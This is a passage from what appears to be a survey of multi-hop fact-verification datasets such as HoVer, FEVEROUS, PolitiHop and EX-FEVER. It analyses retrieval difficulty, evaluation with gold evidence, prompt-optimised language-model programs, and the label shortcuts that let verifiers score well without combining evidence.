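*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extends FEVER to tables as well as text. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduces PolitiHop, a small collection of real political claims. *EX-FEVER* (2023) pairs multi-hop claims with written explanations.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | What makes them multi-hop | Labels | Written explanations | Claims |
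|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | Workers rewrote HotpotQA questions | Descriptions from further articles replace names | Supported, not supported | No | 26,171 |
| FEVEROUS | Workers wrote them from a Wikipedia passage or table | Some claims had to use several pages | Supported, refuted, not enough information | No | 87,026 |
| PolitiHop | Public figures and social media posts | Nothing; annotators picked the sentences needed | True, half-true, false | No | 500 |
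| EX-FEVER | Workers wrote them from linked Wikipedia articles | Descriptions from linked articles replace phrases | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Yes | 61,265 |

For FEVEROUS, a worker saw four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and wrote three claims. The first used only that material. The second had to go beyond it, and half the time had to use several pages. The third altered one of the other two. The procedure thus required several pages for about one claim in six, plus any altered versions of those claims. Annotators could also mark multi-hop reasoning as a claim's main difficulty, but that category included claims whose evidence came from two sections of the same article.

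Pan and colleagues made FEVEROUS-S by selecting the 2,962 FEVEROUS development claims whose evidence consists entirely of sentences. Papers that test on HoVer usually also test on FEVEROUS-S, and *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* still did so in 2026. The selection doesn't require evidence from more than one page, so a high score on FEVEROUS-S is weaker evidence of multi-hop reasoning than its use alongside HoVer suggests. Gong and colleagues also describe its claims as less complex than HoVer's.

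Aly and colleagues separated REFUTED from NOT ENOUGH INFO by asking annotators whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence. Under this rule, the sentence about Shakira is enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", whereas in FEVER the same sentence leaves the claim undecided. Aly and colleagues also required evidence for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which make up 5% of the dataset but 19% of its test set.

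HoVer's labellers all received the same evidence sentences, and their agreement was 0.63. FEVEROUS annotators had to find the evidence themselves, and their overall kappa was 0.65. When they chose identical evidence for a claim, their agreement on the verdict was 0.92. Those claims may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that much of HoVer's disagreement came from its claims and label definitions.

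PolitiHop is the only one of the four whose claims were not written for a dataset. For each claim, annotators read the article about it on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and selected sets of sentences that were enough to reach a verdict. Ostrowski and colleagues report that 24.8% of the claims need only one sentence, a far smaller share than in FEVER. But a hop in PolitiHop is a step between sentences of a single article. The journalist who wrote it had already gathered the facts, done most of the work of connecting separate sources, and reached a conclusion.

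Ostrowski and colleagues also planned a label for insufficient evidence, but dropped it because it was rare and annotators disagreed about it, much as HoVer's annotators did. Of the 200 test claims, 149 are labelled false, so a verifier that always answers "false" has an accuracy of about 75% but a macro F1 of only 0.29. The articles also contain stock phrases. *Causal Walk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports that a sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" appears 85 times in the training set, mostly with false claims. A verifier can learn to predict "false" from this sentence without connecting any evidence, and Zhang and colleagues built altered versions of PolitiHop to test for such shortcuts.

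EX-FEVER was built most like HoVer. Workers started from one Wikipedia article and replaced a phrase with a description from a linked article. For example, the page on "Bohemian Rhapsody" says that Freddie Mercury wrote the song for the album *A Night at the Opera*, so the claim describes the album by its release date, 21 November 1975, instead of naming it. Repeating this step gives a 3-hop claim. Workers then changed the supported claim to make a refuted one, for instance by moving the release to December.

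They also wrote an explanation for each verdict. The explanation for a supported claim has one sentence per document, with only the information the claim needs. The explanation for the altered date is that the album came out on 21 November, not 21 December. Researchers can compare a verifier's stated reasoning directly with these explanations, whereas HoVer's marked sentences allow only an indirect comparison.

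*EX-FEVER* criticises HoVer's two labels as an oversimplification and uses three, in nearly equal numbers. The weakness of its NOT ENOUGH INFO claims is that about 78% of them, by the dataset's own counts, are new claims that workers wrote and that are unrelated to the information in the documents. These include all the 2-hop claims with that label and about half of the 3-hop ones. For the other 3-hop claims, the team removed a supporting document and left the supported claim unchanged. This is a good test of whether a verifier detects a missing link, because the wording of the claim cannot reveal the label.

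Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested the effect of this difference on scientific claims by training the same model on different kinds of insufficient evidence. The test set had 54 claims whose evidence was related but, according to human judges, insufficient. After training with unrelated passages, the model recognised only 21.6% of these cases and usually answered that the evidence supported the claim. After training with passages that resembled the claim but did not settle it, the model recognised 69.1%. EX-FEVER's unrelated claims may be harder than random passages. Its paper quotes one about an award for the comics writer Louise Simonson, which could well share a subject with the documents paired with it. Even so, a model could score high on this label largely by noticing that the evidence is about something else.

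### What the datasets of 2025 and 2026 add

Recent work mostly reuses these datasets. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests its method on HoVer and EX-FEVER. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) combines FEVER, HoVer and WiCE into a benchmark for ranking evidence. It notes that HoVer has a single gold evidence set for each claim, while FEVER often has several. A system therefore gets no credit on HoVer for finding equally good evidence on a different page.

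Researchers have usually used language models to write new multi-hop claims. *InteGround* (2025) contains 1,625 items. A model wrote some of them by turning multi-hop questions and their answers into statements, a task that HoVer gave to paid workers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) generates 25,200 multi-hop examples from Wikipedia to train a verifier, but keeps HoVer as one of its tests. *FactCG* (2025) also generates training claims. It counts hops along chains of connected entities within a document, so its multi-hop claims may involve only one document.

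*Demystifying deep search* (2025) presents a question-answering benchmark with a check that HoVer lacks. It removed one piece of evidence at a time and kept a question only if a language model could no longer answer it correctly. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the questions that had passed the automatic checks and accepted 200. If more than half of such questions can fail a human review, HoVer's hop counts deserve some caution. They record how many articles were used to write a claim, but no one tested whether each article was necessary.

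## What gets harder with more documents, and what gold evidence removes

HoVer's first results, from 2020, show what changes as claims draw on more documents. Jiang and colleagues tested a pipeline typical of its time. It ranked Wikipedia introductions by the words and word pairs they shared with the claim, giving rare ones more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and kept the top 20. Separately trained BERT models then chose up to five of these documents, chose sentences from them and gave the verdict. The team also tested the verdict model alone with gold evidence, and had people check 100 claims. The search figures below cover only the SUPPORTED claims in the development set.

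| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds every supporting document in its top 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 23.1% |
| Search finds every supporting document in its top 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 44.6% |
| BERT's accuracy with gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Human accuracy with gold documents | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

Between two hops and four, the search's success rate in the top 100 drops by 64 percentage points. BERT's accuracy with gold evidence is highest at three hops and drops by only about one point between two hops and four, which is well within the margin of error for sets of this size. In these results, claims with more hops are harder because their evidence is harder to find, since judging them is about equally hard at every length.

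Jiang and colleagues conclude more broadly that the decline with hop count shows a need for many-hop reasoning. But the decline they measured was in retrieval, their main interest. A paper that skips retrieval and cites HoVer's difficulty as a sign that its verifier reasons over many hops is relying on a retrieval result.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the right documents from those retrieved. When Jiang and colleagues ensured that the candidates included all the gold documents, BERT picked exactly the right set for 50.9% of 2-hop claims but only 26.2% of 4-hop claims. Sentence selection improved with more hops, with F1 rising from 68.3 at two hops to 76.4 at four. The model was selecting sentences from five documents, which they point out is easier when four of the five are relevant than when two are. Supplying the gold documents can therefore make longer claims easier.

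### Why a search has to wait for an earlier one

*Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021), which introduces a retrieval system of the same name, uses a HoVer claim about the baseball umpire Red Flaherty to explain the problem. The claim is that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game Flaherty umpired was elected to the Baseball Hall of Fame. Flaherty's page lists the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970. The page on the 1965 series names Sandy Koufax as its MVP, and Koufax's page reports his election.

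The claim mentions neither 1965 nor Koufax, so a search on its words alone has no good basis for ranking Koufax's page above those of other Hall of Fame players. A system has to read Flaherty's page to learn which series to look up, and then the series page to learn which player to look up.

A mistake in one search carries into the next. If the first search returns the film-maker Robert Flaherty, the next one starts from the wrong person. If the system picks the 1958 series, it goes on to the wrong player. The 1970 series would work, because its MVP, Brooks Robinson, is also in the Hall of Fame, but that route gets no credit because it isn't in HoVer's single set of gold evidence.

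Suppose a system finds each document with probability *p*, provided it already has the earlier ones. The probability of finding all *k* documents is then:

P(all *k* documents) = *p*^*k*

If the system finds each document 90% of the time, it has complete evidence for 81% of 2-hop claims, 73% of 3-hop claims and 66% of 4-hop claims. To have complete evidence for 90% of 4-hop claims, it would need to find each document about 97.4% of the time.

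The word-matching search's success rate falls much faster than this. It found all the documents for 80% of 2-hop claims, which corresponds to about 89% per document. At that rate it would have found them all for 72% of 3-hop claims and 64% of 4-hop claims, but it did so for only 39% and 16%. The added documents must therefore be harder to find individually. This fits the way HoVer's workers lengthened claims, by replacing the name of a page with a description.

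### The HoVer score and verdicts on incomplete evidence

The HoVer score requires the right verdict and a supporting sentence from every supporting document. Suppose a system finds the pages on Flaherty and Koufax, misses the one on the 1965 series and correctly answers SUPPORTED. Its accuracy goes up but its HoVer score does not. Unlike the FEVER score, the HoVer score requires evidence for every verdict, so a system that returns no evidence scores zero.

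On the development set, Jiang and colleagues' pipeline gave the right verdict for 73.7% of claims, but its HoVer score was 14.5%. The difference is the roughly 59% of claims for which the pipeline reached the right verdict without a supporting sentence from every document. These claims make up four out of five of its correct verdicts.

Some of these verdicts may have had a reasonable basis. NOT-SUPPORTED is the right label when the documents fail to support a claim, so missing evidence is a reason to choose it. A single page can also be enough to reject a claim with a false detail. But only half of the development claims are NOT-SUPPORTED, so they cannot account for the whole 59%. Even if the pipeline labeled all 2,000 of them correctly on incomplete evidence, that would leave about 370 SUPPORTED claims that it labeled correctly while missing evidence from at least one document. The real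 number is probably higher, since the pipeline is unlikely to have labeled every NOT-SUPPORTED claim correctly.

The verifier in this pipeline was trained on retrieved evidence. The team also tested the verifier trained on gold evidence, which scored 81.2% when given gold evidence. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy fell to 67.6%, only four points above a model that saw no evidence, and its HoVer score was 14.9%. Training on retrieved evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points but did not increase the number of correct verdicts backed by complete evidence. The net gain came entirely from claims with some evidence missing, so the model had become better at guessing from partial evidence.

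People's accuracy fell much less when they had to search. With unlimited time, Wikipedia's own search and a program that fetched pages by title, they judged 88% of the claims correctly, compared with 90% when they received the gold documents. Their HoVer score was 81%. They selected exactly the marked sentences for only 56% of all claims and 42% of four-hop claims. People can evidently disagree about which sentences matter, which is a good reason for the HoVer score to require only one from each document.

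### Retrieval in several steps

Baleen searches in up to four rounds. In each round it fetches 25 passages, extracts the most relevant sentences and adds them to the claim to form the next query. After the first round on the Flaherty claim, for example, the query includes the sentence that lists the four World Series. Khattab and colleagues designed the retriever to match only part of a query to each page, so it can match a World Series page even though the query also contains the words "Hall of Fame".

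After four rounds, Baleen had every supporting document among its 100 passages for 92.2% of SUPPORTED development claims, up from 44.6% for the word-matching search. The rate was 97.7% for two-hop claims, 93.1% for three-hop claims and 85.1% for four-hop claims. The chance of missing a document still grows with each hop, but the success rate per document is much higher, at 96% to 99%. On the hidden test set, the HoVer score rose from 15.3% to 57.5%.

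Verdict accuracy rose far less, from 73.7% to 84.5% on the development set. Baleen also used a larger verifier model, so better evidence may explain only part of that gain. Accuracy is evidently a poor measure of how well a system finds evidence. On the test set, Baleen still reached the right verdict without complete evidence for about 27% of claims.

Khattab and colleagues also report results after each round. For 4-hop claims, Baleen selected exactly the right sentences 4.3% of the time after one round, 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. The fourth round added almost nothing, probably because few claims need four searches in sequence. For instance, the 4-hop Ford Fusion claim with Trevor Bayne needs only two rounds, and the one with the Marlboro 500 needs three.

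Other systems use variations of this approach. *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions (Full Thesis)* (2024) describes the Iterator, which selected exactly the right sentences for 46.8% of development claims, compared with 39.2% for Baleen. Baleen did better on four-hop claims, with 33.3% to the Iterator's 27.5%. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that simply adding earlier evidence to the claim loses information about how the facts relate. Their system links the words of the claim and the evidence in a graph and uses the graph to compute the next query.

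### Language-model programs scored on HoVer

Many recent HoVer scores come from research on writing prompts automatically. DSPy, a programming framework, lets a developer specify a series of language-model calls and have an optimiser word the prompts. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) includes code for a DSPy program for HoVer. The program retrieves seven passages using the claim as the search query. A language model summarises them and writes a second query, and the program repeats the process for a third query. It returns up to 21 passages but does not give a verdict on the claim.

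Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) test their optimiser, GEPA, on a program with the same steps. GEPA has a language model read records of the program's runs, including lists of the gold documents it missed, and rewrite the prompts. The score is the share of 300 test claims for which the program retrieves all the gold documents. It rose from 35.3% to 52.3% with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and from 46.3% to 56.7% with GPT-4.1 Mini in the best version. Because these HoVer scores measure retrieval, they can't be compared with verification accuracies, where 56.7% would be barely better than guessing.

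Papers can also use different programs. Agrawal and colleagues took their program from *LangProBe* (2025), a collection of language-model programs, but they allow up to three rounds instead of its default of seven for HoVer. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) uses four rounds and up to 100 passages, and reports Recall@100, which measures whether the gold passages are among those 100.

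Scores also vary between runs. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the basic version of GEPA with three random seeds. HoVer scores averaged 46.2% with GPT-4.1 Mini (standard deviation 2.1 points) and 44.4% with Qwen3 8B (3.0 points), compared with the 51.7% and 52.3% that Agrawal and colleagues had reported. Zhao, Yang and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode, which may explain some of Qwen's lower score.

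*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, averaged over five runs with the program and data splits from *GEPA*. GPT-4.1 Mini reached 59.1% with prompts that GPT-5 wrote. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters reached 60.4% with prompts it wrote itself, and one with 9 billion reached 57.1%. The larger Qwen model is more than 13 times the size of the smaller one but scored only about three points higher, which suggests that the program's fixed design, with its few searches, now limits scores more than the language model does.

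| Source | What the HoVer figure measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | All supporting documents in 100, SUPPORTED development claims | 44.6% |
| Khattab and colleagues | All supporting documents in 100, SUPPORTED development claims | 92.2% (94.5% when combined with a second pipeline) |
| Khattab and colleagues | HoVer score, test set | 57.5% |
| *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions (Full Thesis)* | Exact set of supporting sentences, development set | 46.8% |
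| Agrawal and colleagues | All gold documents after up to three searches, 300 claims | 56.7% |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | All gold documents after up to three searches, 300 claims | 60.4% |

Baleen, from 2021, still has the highest retrieval figures, but they can't be compared directly with those of later language-model programs. Baleen's developers trained it on HoVer's training set, and its 92.2% allows 100 passages and excludes NOT-SUPPORTED claims. The optimisers work with 150 training and 300 validation claims, and a program that takes seven passages from each of three searches returns about a fifth as many passages as Baleen. The optimised programs also used small or mid-sized models, so their scores do not show what a leading model of late 2026 could find with unrestricted use of a search tool.

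Papers that focus on verdicts often use simple search. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* retrieves ten documents for each HoVer claim with BM25, which matches words as TF-IDF does, and reports macro F1 for the verdicts. In 2020, the top ten documents from TF-IDF included all the needed evidence for only 3% of SUPPORTED 4-hop claims. If BM25 does about as well and later steps do not fill the gaps, most of the 4-hop verdicts are based on incomplete evidence.

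### Search agents

A search agent decides what to look up and when to stop. Recent studies of agents show that both decisions can go wrong, though they mostly use other datasets. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) tested agents on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset. An agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of the questions. One built on a 7-billion-parameter model almost always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of the questions a separate checking model found that its evidence did not cover every hop. When Roh and Han made this agent continue on 511 such questions from HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

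*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) measures verdict accuracy on 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Accuracy was 38.1% with a single search, 47.6% with an agent that could search a second time, and 87.3% with gold evidence. On 55 climate claims, the agent did slightly worse than a single search (56.4% against 60.0%), and accuracy with gold evidence was 70.9%. These samples are small, but on AVeriTeC the gap between the agent and gold evidence is about 40 points.

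*MExAS* (2026) uses HoVer for a different task. The agent receives a collection of 7,248 documents and has to return every claim that its own evidence paragraphs contradict. The score measures how thoroughly an agent works through a collection, but is a poor measure of whether it could find the evidence for one claim in Wikipedia.

### What gold evidence hands over

An experimenter who supplies gold evidence answers several questions that a system would otherwise have to answer while searching. The Flaherty claim illustrates them.

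| What the verifier receives | What this settles in the Flaherty claim |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Which sentences matter on the pages about Flaherty, the 1965 series and Koufax |
| The number of documents | The claim needs three, which a system in open retrieval does not know |
| The bridge entities | The series is that of 1965 and the player is Koufax, though the claim names neither |
| No distractors | There is no other World Series, no other Hall of Fame player and no Robert Flaherty |

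Gold evidence supplies the bridge entity and omits distractors, so a verifier can succeed without linking the facts. Koufax is the only player in the evidence, so the verifier cannot pick the wrong one. It can match "MVP" in one sentence and "Hall of Fame" in another without checking that both are about the same person. If the evidence also included the MVP of the 1958 series, the verifier would have to track which player each sentence described.

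The number of documents can also affect the verdict. Hop count and label are correlated in HoVer's training set, so a verifier trained on gold evidence could learn to associate a longer list of sentences with NOT-SUPPORTED.

Gold evidence also removes the need to decide when to stop searching. The annotators have already decided that nothing else is needed, so the verifier can answer NOT-SUPPORTED at once if the sentences do not establish the claim. In open retrieval, the missing fact may be on a page the system has not yet found.

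### The case for supplying it

This help is also the reason to use gold evidence, because it lets a developer test judging separately from searching. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, first against small stores that contained only annotated evidence. A single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

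The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model had the complete evidence. It gave no definite verdict in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 it gave one that the system's validation rules overturned. Further searching could not have corrected these errors. Methods that searched repeatedly made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

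When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full document collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the search strategies they tried made up the loss. The test with annotated evidence showed that many of the errors had a cause other than the search. A developer who had only the full-collection results might reasonably have blamed the search for every error.

Gold evidence also makes verifiers easier to compare. If two systems each find their own evidence, one may score higher only because its search is better. Fixed evidence saves work too, since the sentences come with the dataset and nobody has to build an index of millions of pages. It also removes one source of variation between runs, but others remain. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent one model identical requests for all 293 claims a second time, 20 verdicts changed, although accuracy changed by only one claim on each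 dataset.

Verifiers can also be compared fairly without gold evidence. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* gives all its language-model methods the same retrieval settings, and Pavlíček and colleagues had ten models judge the same saved passages. An experimenter could likewise save the results of an ordinary search, with the distractors and gaps left in, and have every verifier judge the same realistic evidence. This would take little extra work.

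A gold-evidence score estimates how often a verifier is right when the evidence is complete and contains nothing irrelevant. It can show that one verifier is better than another under those conditions, and the errors it counts cannot come from retrieval. It does not predict how well the same verifier will do in open retrieval, where BERT's score fell from 81.2% to 67.6%. Other systems can also exceed it with evidence they find themselves, as Baleen did by reaching 84.5%.

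BERT's nearly constant accuracy from two hops to four is harder to interpret, because a model that never connected the documents could also have produced it. If every document added a step that the verifier had to get right, errors would compound as they do in a search, and a verifier that was right on 79.8% of 2-hop claims would be right on only about 64% of 4-hop claims. BERT was right on 78.6%. This calculation is crude, because a mistaken step does not always change the verdict and one false detail can be enough to reject a claim.

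## How a verifier can be right without combining the evidence

Many papers that test verifiers on HoVer with gold evidence read a high score as a sign of reasoning across documents. For a single claim, the argument runs like this:

1. The claim needs all its supporting sentences.
2. The verifier received all of them.
3. The verifier gave the right verdict.
4. Therefore, the verifier combined them.

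The first premise is true of most SUPPORTED claims but false of many NOT-SUPPORTED ones, because one false detail can be enough to reject a claim. Gold evidence guarantees the second premise, and the dataset's label determines whether the third is true. Even when all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Saying that a claim needs its supporting sentences means that nobody has good grounds to accept it without them. But a verifier only has to output one of two labels, and it can output the right one without good grounds. The argument also needs the premise that the verifier would have got the verdict wrong if it had not combined the sentences.

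A simple formula shows how much depends on this premise. Let *s* be the share of claims on which a verifier combines the evidence, *a* its accuracy on those claims and *b* its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

BERT scored 81.2% on HoVer with gold evidence. People scored 90.0%, which can stand in for *a*. If BERT guessed whenever it didn't combine the evidence, *b* would be 50%, and it must have combined the evidence for about 78% of claims. If *b* is 75%, that share falls to 41%. If *b* is 81.2%, BERT could have reached its score without combining any evidence. The score is therefore weak evidence of composition unless we know how well a verifier can do without it. A verifier can do better than guessing without combining the evidence in at least four ways.

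### What the wording of a claim gives away

Jiang and colleagues ran a test on HoVer's development set in which the model received only the claim. The table compares the results with BERT's accuracy when it also had the gold evidence.

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Claim and gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
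| Gain from the evidence, in points | 22.3 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the claims contain only limited clues to their labels and that evidence helps significantly. The gain shows that BERT used the evidence, which must have corrected its verdict on at least 17.5% of the claims. But guessing would score about 50%, so BERT could get 13.7 of the 31.2 points between guessing and the gold-evidence score without any evidence.

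The gain is smallest for 4-hop claims, which should require combining the most evidence. Part of the reason may be that most 2-hop claims in HoVer's training set are supported, so a model trained on it accepts too many of them. The evidence can correct that mistake, which would make the gain for 2-hop claims look larger.

Some altered claims are odd enough to reject without checking Wikipedia. One 3-hop claim lists a film director's other credits as *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and Steve Jaggi. A program had replaced a film title with a person's name.

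Researchers had already found a stronger form of this problem in FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without their evidence. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same one of the three labels. The best system from the 2018 competition, which used evidence, scored only eight points higher than BERT.

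To find the clues, they ranked two-word phrases by how strongly each one went with a label. Their measure, local mutual information, is defined for a phrase *w* and a label *l* as:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general. Multiplying by p(*w*, *l*), the frequency of the phrase and label together, keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. For REFUTED, the top phrase was "did not". Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were similar. Annotators evidently used the same few phrases when they had to make a claim false.

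A claim-only model can also do well by using facts it learned in training. Schuster and colleagues tested this by running an older model with word representations learned from a large body of text, then with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the model's gain over guessing came from the claims themselves.

### Four pairs from one

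Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the wording of a claim is no help. They started from a claim and its evidence and wrote a second pair with the same label but contradictory facts. Crossing the two pairs gives two more, with the opposite label. One of their examples is about Aristotle:

| | Evidence: he joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Rewritten evidence: he never visited Athens |
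|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens" | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
| "Aristotle did not visit Athens" | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

Every claim appears once with each label, so the phrase "did not" in a claim no longer predicts the label. A verifier that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict both times it sees a claim, so it is right exactly half the time. The full symmetric test set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, made from 239 original pairs.

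BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, and the accuracy of the competition's winning system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. The new scores look close to guessing, but they are well above what a verifier would get by using the claim alone. They cover only the three new pairs in each group of four. If such a verifier judges the original pair correctly, it will be wrong when the same claim appears with rewritten evidence and right on one of the two pairs with the new claim, which gives it one in three. The models must therefore have been using the evidence to some extent, though far less reliably than their ordinary scores suggested.

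Schuster and colleagues also retrained BERT after giving more weight to claims in which a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label. Accuracy on the new pairs rose only to 61.6%, so either the correction was incomplete or the phrases were not the only cause of the drop. Some of the drop may come from evidence that contradicts well-known facts, for example by saying that Aristotle never visited Athens.

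FEVER has three labels and HoVer two, so their claim-only scores are not directly comparable. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) allows a closer comparison because it reports results on FEVER without the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 79.1% accuracy from the claim alone and 92.2% with a sentence of evidence. HoVer's claim-only accuracy of 63.7% is much lower, even allowing for BERT being the weaker model, so its designers' precautions with negation and word substitution may have helped. HoVer's NOT-SUPPORTED label also includes unproven claims, which may be harder to spot from their wording than false ones.

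Evidence can contain clues to the label, such as the stock sentence about flagged posts that Zhang and colleagues found in PolitiHop. This is less of a problem in HoVer, because an altered claim keeps the evidence of the original. For example, the same sentences about Tom Dey appear with both a supported claim and an unsupported one, so a verifier can't infer the label from them alone.

### One decisive sentence

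A claim that joins several conditions holds only if all of them hold, and *GraphCheck* applies this rule. A language model splits the claim into simple facts and fills in the unnamed people and things, and then a verifier checks each fact separately. If any fact is unsupported, that version of the claim is labeled NOT-SUPPORTED. A single sentence of evidence can therefore be enough to reject a claim, although accepting it requires evidence for every part.

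The altered version of HoVer's 2-hop claim about *Shanghai Noon* changes the film's director from American to Danish. A verifier can refute it with the single sentence that introduces Tom Dey as an American film director, because Dey is the only director in the evidence. A strict reader would also want to confirm that Dey is the director the claim describes, but the next sentence on his page lists *Shanghai Noon* and the other three films in the claim.

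For comparison, here is a made-up claim: *Shanghai Noon*, in which Roger Yuan appeared, was the directorial debut of an American born in 1961. According to the evidence, Yuan appeared in the film, it was Dey's directorial debut, and both men are American. Yuan was born in 1961 and Dey in 1965. Each part of the claim is true of someone, but the American born in 1961 is Yuan, not the director. To reject the claim, a verifier has to take Dey's name from the film's page and find his birth date.

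The table shows what three imaginary verifiers would answer. One checks each part of a claim separately, one looks for words in the claim that are missing from the evidence, and one keeps track of who is who.

| Claim about *Shanghai Noon* | Checks parts separately | Looks for missing words | Tracks who is who | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debut of an American (HoVer) | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
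| Debut of a Dane (HoVer) | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED |
| Debut of an American born in 1961 (made up) | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED |

HoVer's own two claims do not distinguish between these verifiers. The supported claim is true of one person, so it also passes when its parts are checked separately. A verifier that checks parts separately goes wrong only when every part of a false claim matches something in the evidence but the matches don't fit together. HoVer has at least one such case, the claim about Christopher's daughter and his sister Kathleen, who were connected with different colleges. Such cases are probably uncommon, because the program that swapped names took the new ones from HotpotQA's distracting paragraphs, not from the other gold documents.

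Some rough arithmetic shows how far this can take a verifier. Suppose half the claims are supported, and each of the others contains one false detail that one of its *k* supporting sentences exposes. A verifier reads just one of those sentences, chosen at random. It answers NOT-SUPPORTED if it sees a conflict and SUPPORTED otherwise. Its accuracy is:

1/2 + 1/(2*k*)

That is 75% for two sentences, 67% for three and 62.5% for four. A verifier that reads all the sentences, but only one at a time, finds every conflict and scores 100%. With real claims, some false details show up only when two sentences are put together. Still, a verifier could reach BERT's 81.2% without ever comparing two sentences.

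### Words that are missing from the evidence

An even simpler verifier would ignore conflicts and answer NOT-SUPPORTED whenever an important word in the claim is missing from the evidence. The sentences about *Shanghai Noon* and Tom Dey contain the main words of the original claim but not "Danish", so this verifier gets both claims right.

Atanasova and colleagues report that in FEVER, the word overlap between a claim and its evidence averages 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims without enough information. They warn that a model can learn to rely on this overlap.

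There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for HoVer, nor a score for a verifier that sees one supporting sentence at a time. The idea that word matching helps a verifier on HoVer is therefore an inference from how its claims were made. Workers wrote the original claims from questions and sentences about the supporting articles. The substitutes came from other articles, a language model's suggestions or a worker's own additions, so they will often be absent from the gold sentences.

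Word matching could catch three of the four unsupported claims about *Shanghai Noon* that Jiang and colleagues print as examples from HoVer. Each of the three contains a word or name that the supporting articles lack ("Danish", "Steve Jaggi" and the *New York Times*). The fourth changes "appeared in" to "starred in". Word matching could miss this change because the film's page uses the word "starring", though about Jackie Chan and two other actors.

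The rule would also reject some claims that the evidence supports. When a worker changed "in 1907" to "in the early 1900s", the new phrase was probably not in the evidence, but the claim still followed from the evidence. An unusual paraphrase would cause the same mistake. Nobody knows how often each case occurs in HoVer, so nobody can say how accurate the rule would be.

Jiang and colleagues designed HoVer so that claims share fewer words with some of their supporting documents, in order to remove word-matching shortcuts. They report that a word-based search rarely finds all the documents for 3-hop and 4-hop claims, which is good evidence that the design worked for retrieval. With gold evidence, though, the verifier already has the right sentences, so it can still reach the right verdict by noticing which words in the claim don't match them.

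Results on EX-FEVER suggest that a claim's wording affects which kind of verifier does well. *GraphCheck* compares its method with FLAN-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, judging the whole claim at once. Both received the gold documents mixed with retrieved ones. On EX-FEVER, judging the whole claim at once gave a higher macro F1, with 89.0 for 2-hop claims and 84.8 for 3-hop claims, against 86.9 and 81.0 for GraphCheck's method. On HoVer, GraphCheck's method scored higher at every hop count. The paper attributes the difference to how closely EX-FEVER's claims follow the wording of the gold documents. In one example, the actress Kristen Bell performed on Broadway in "a 1953 play by American playwright Arthur Miller", and the page on *The Crucible* introduces the play in exactly the same words.

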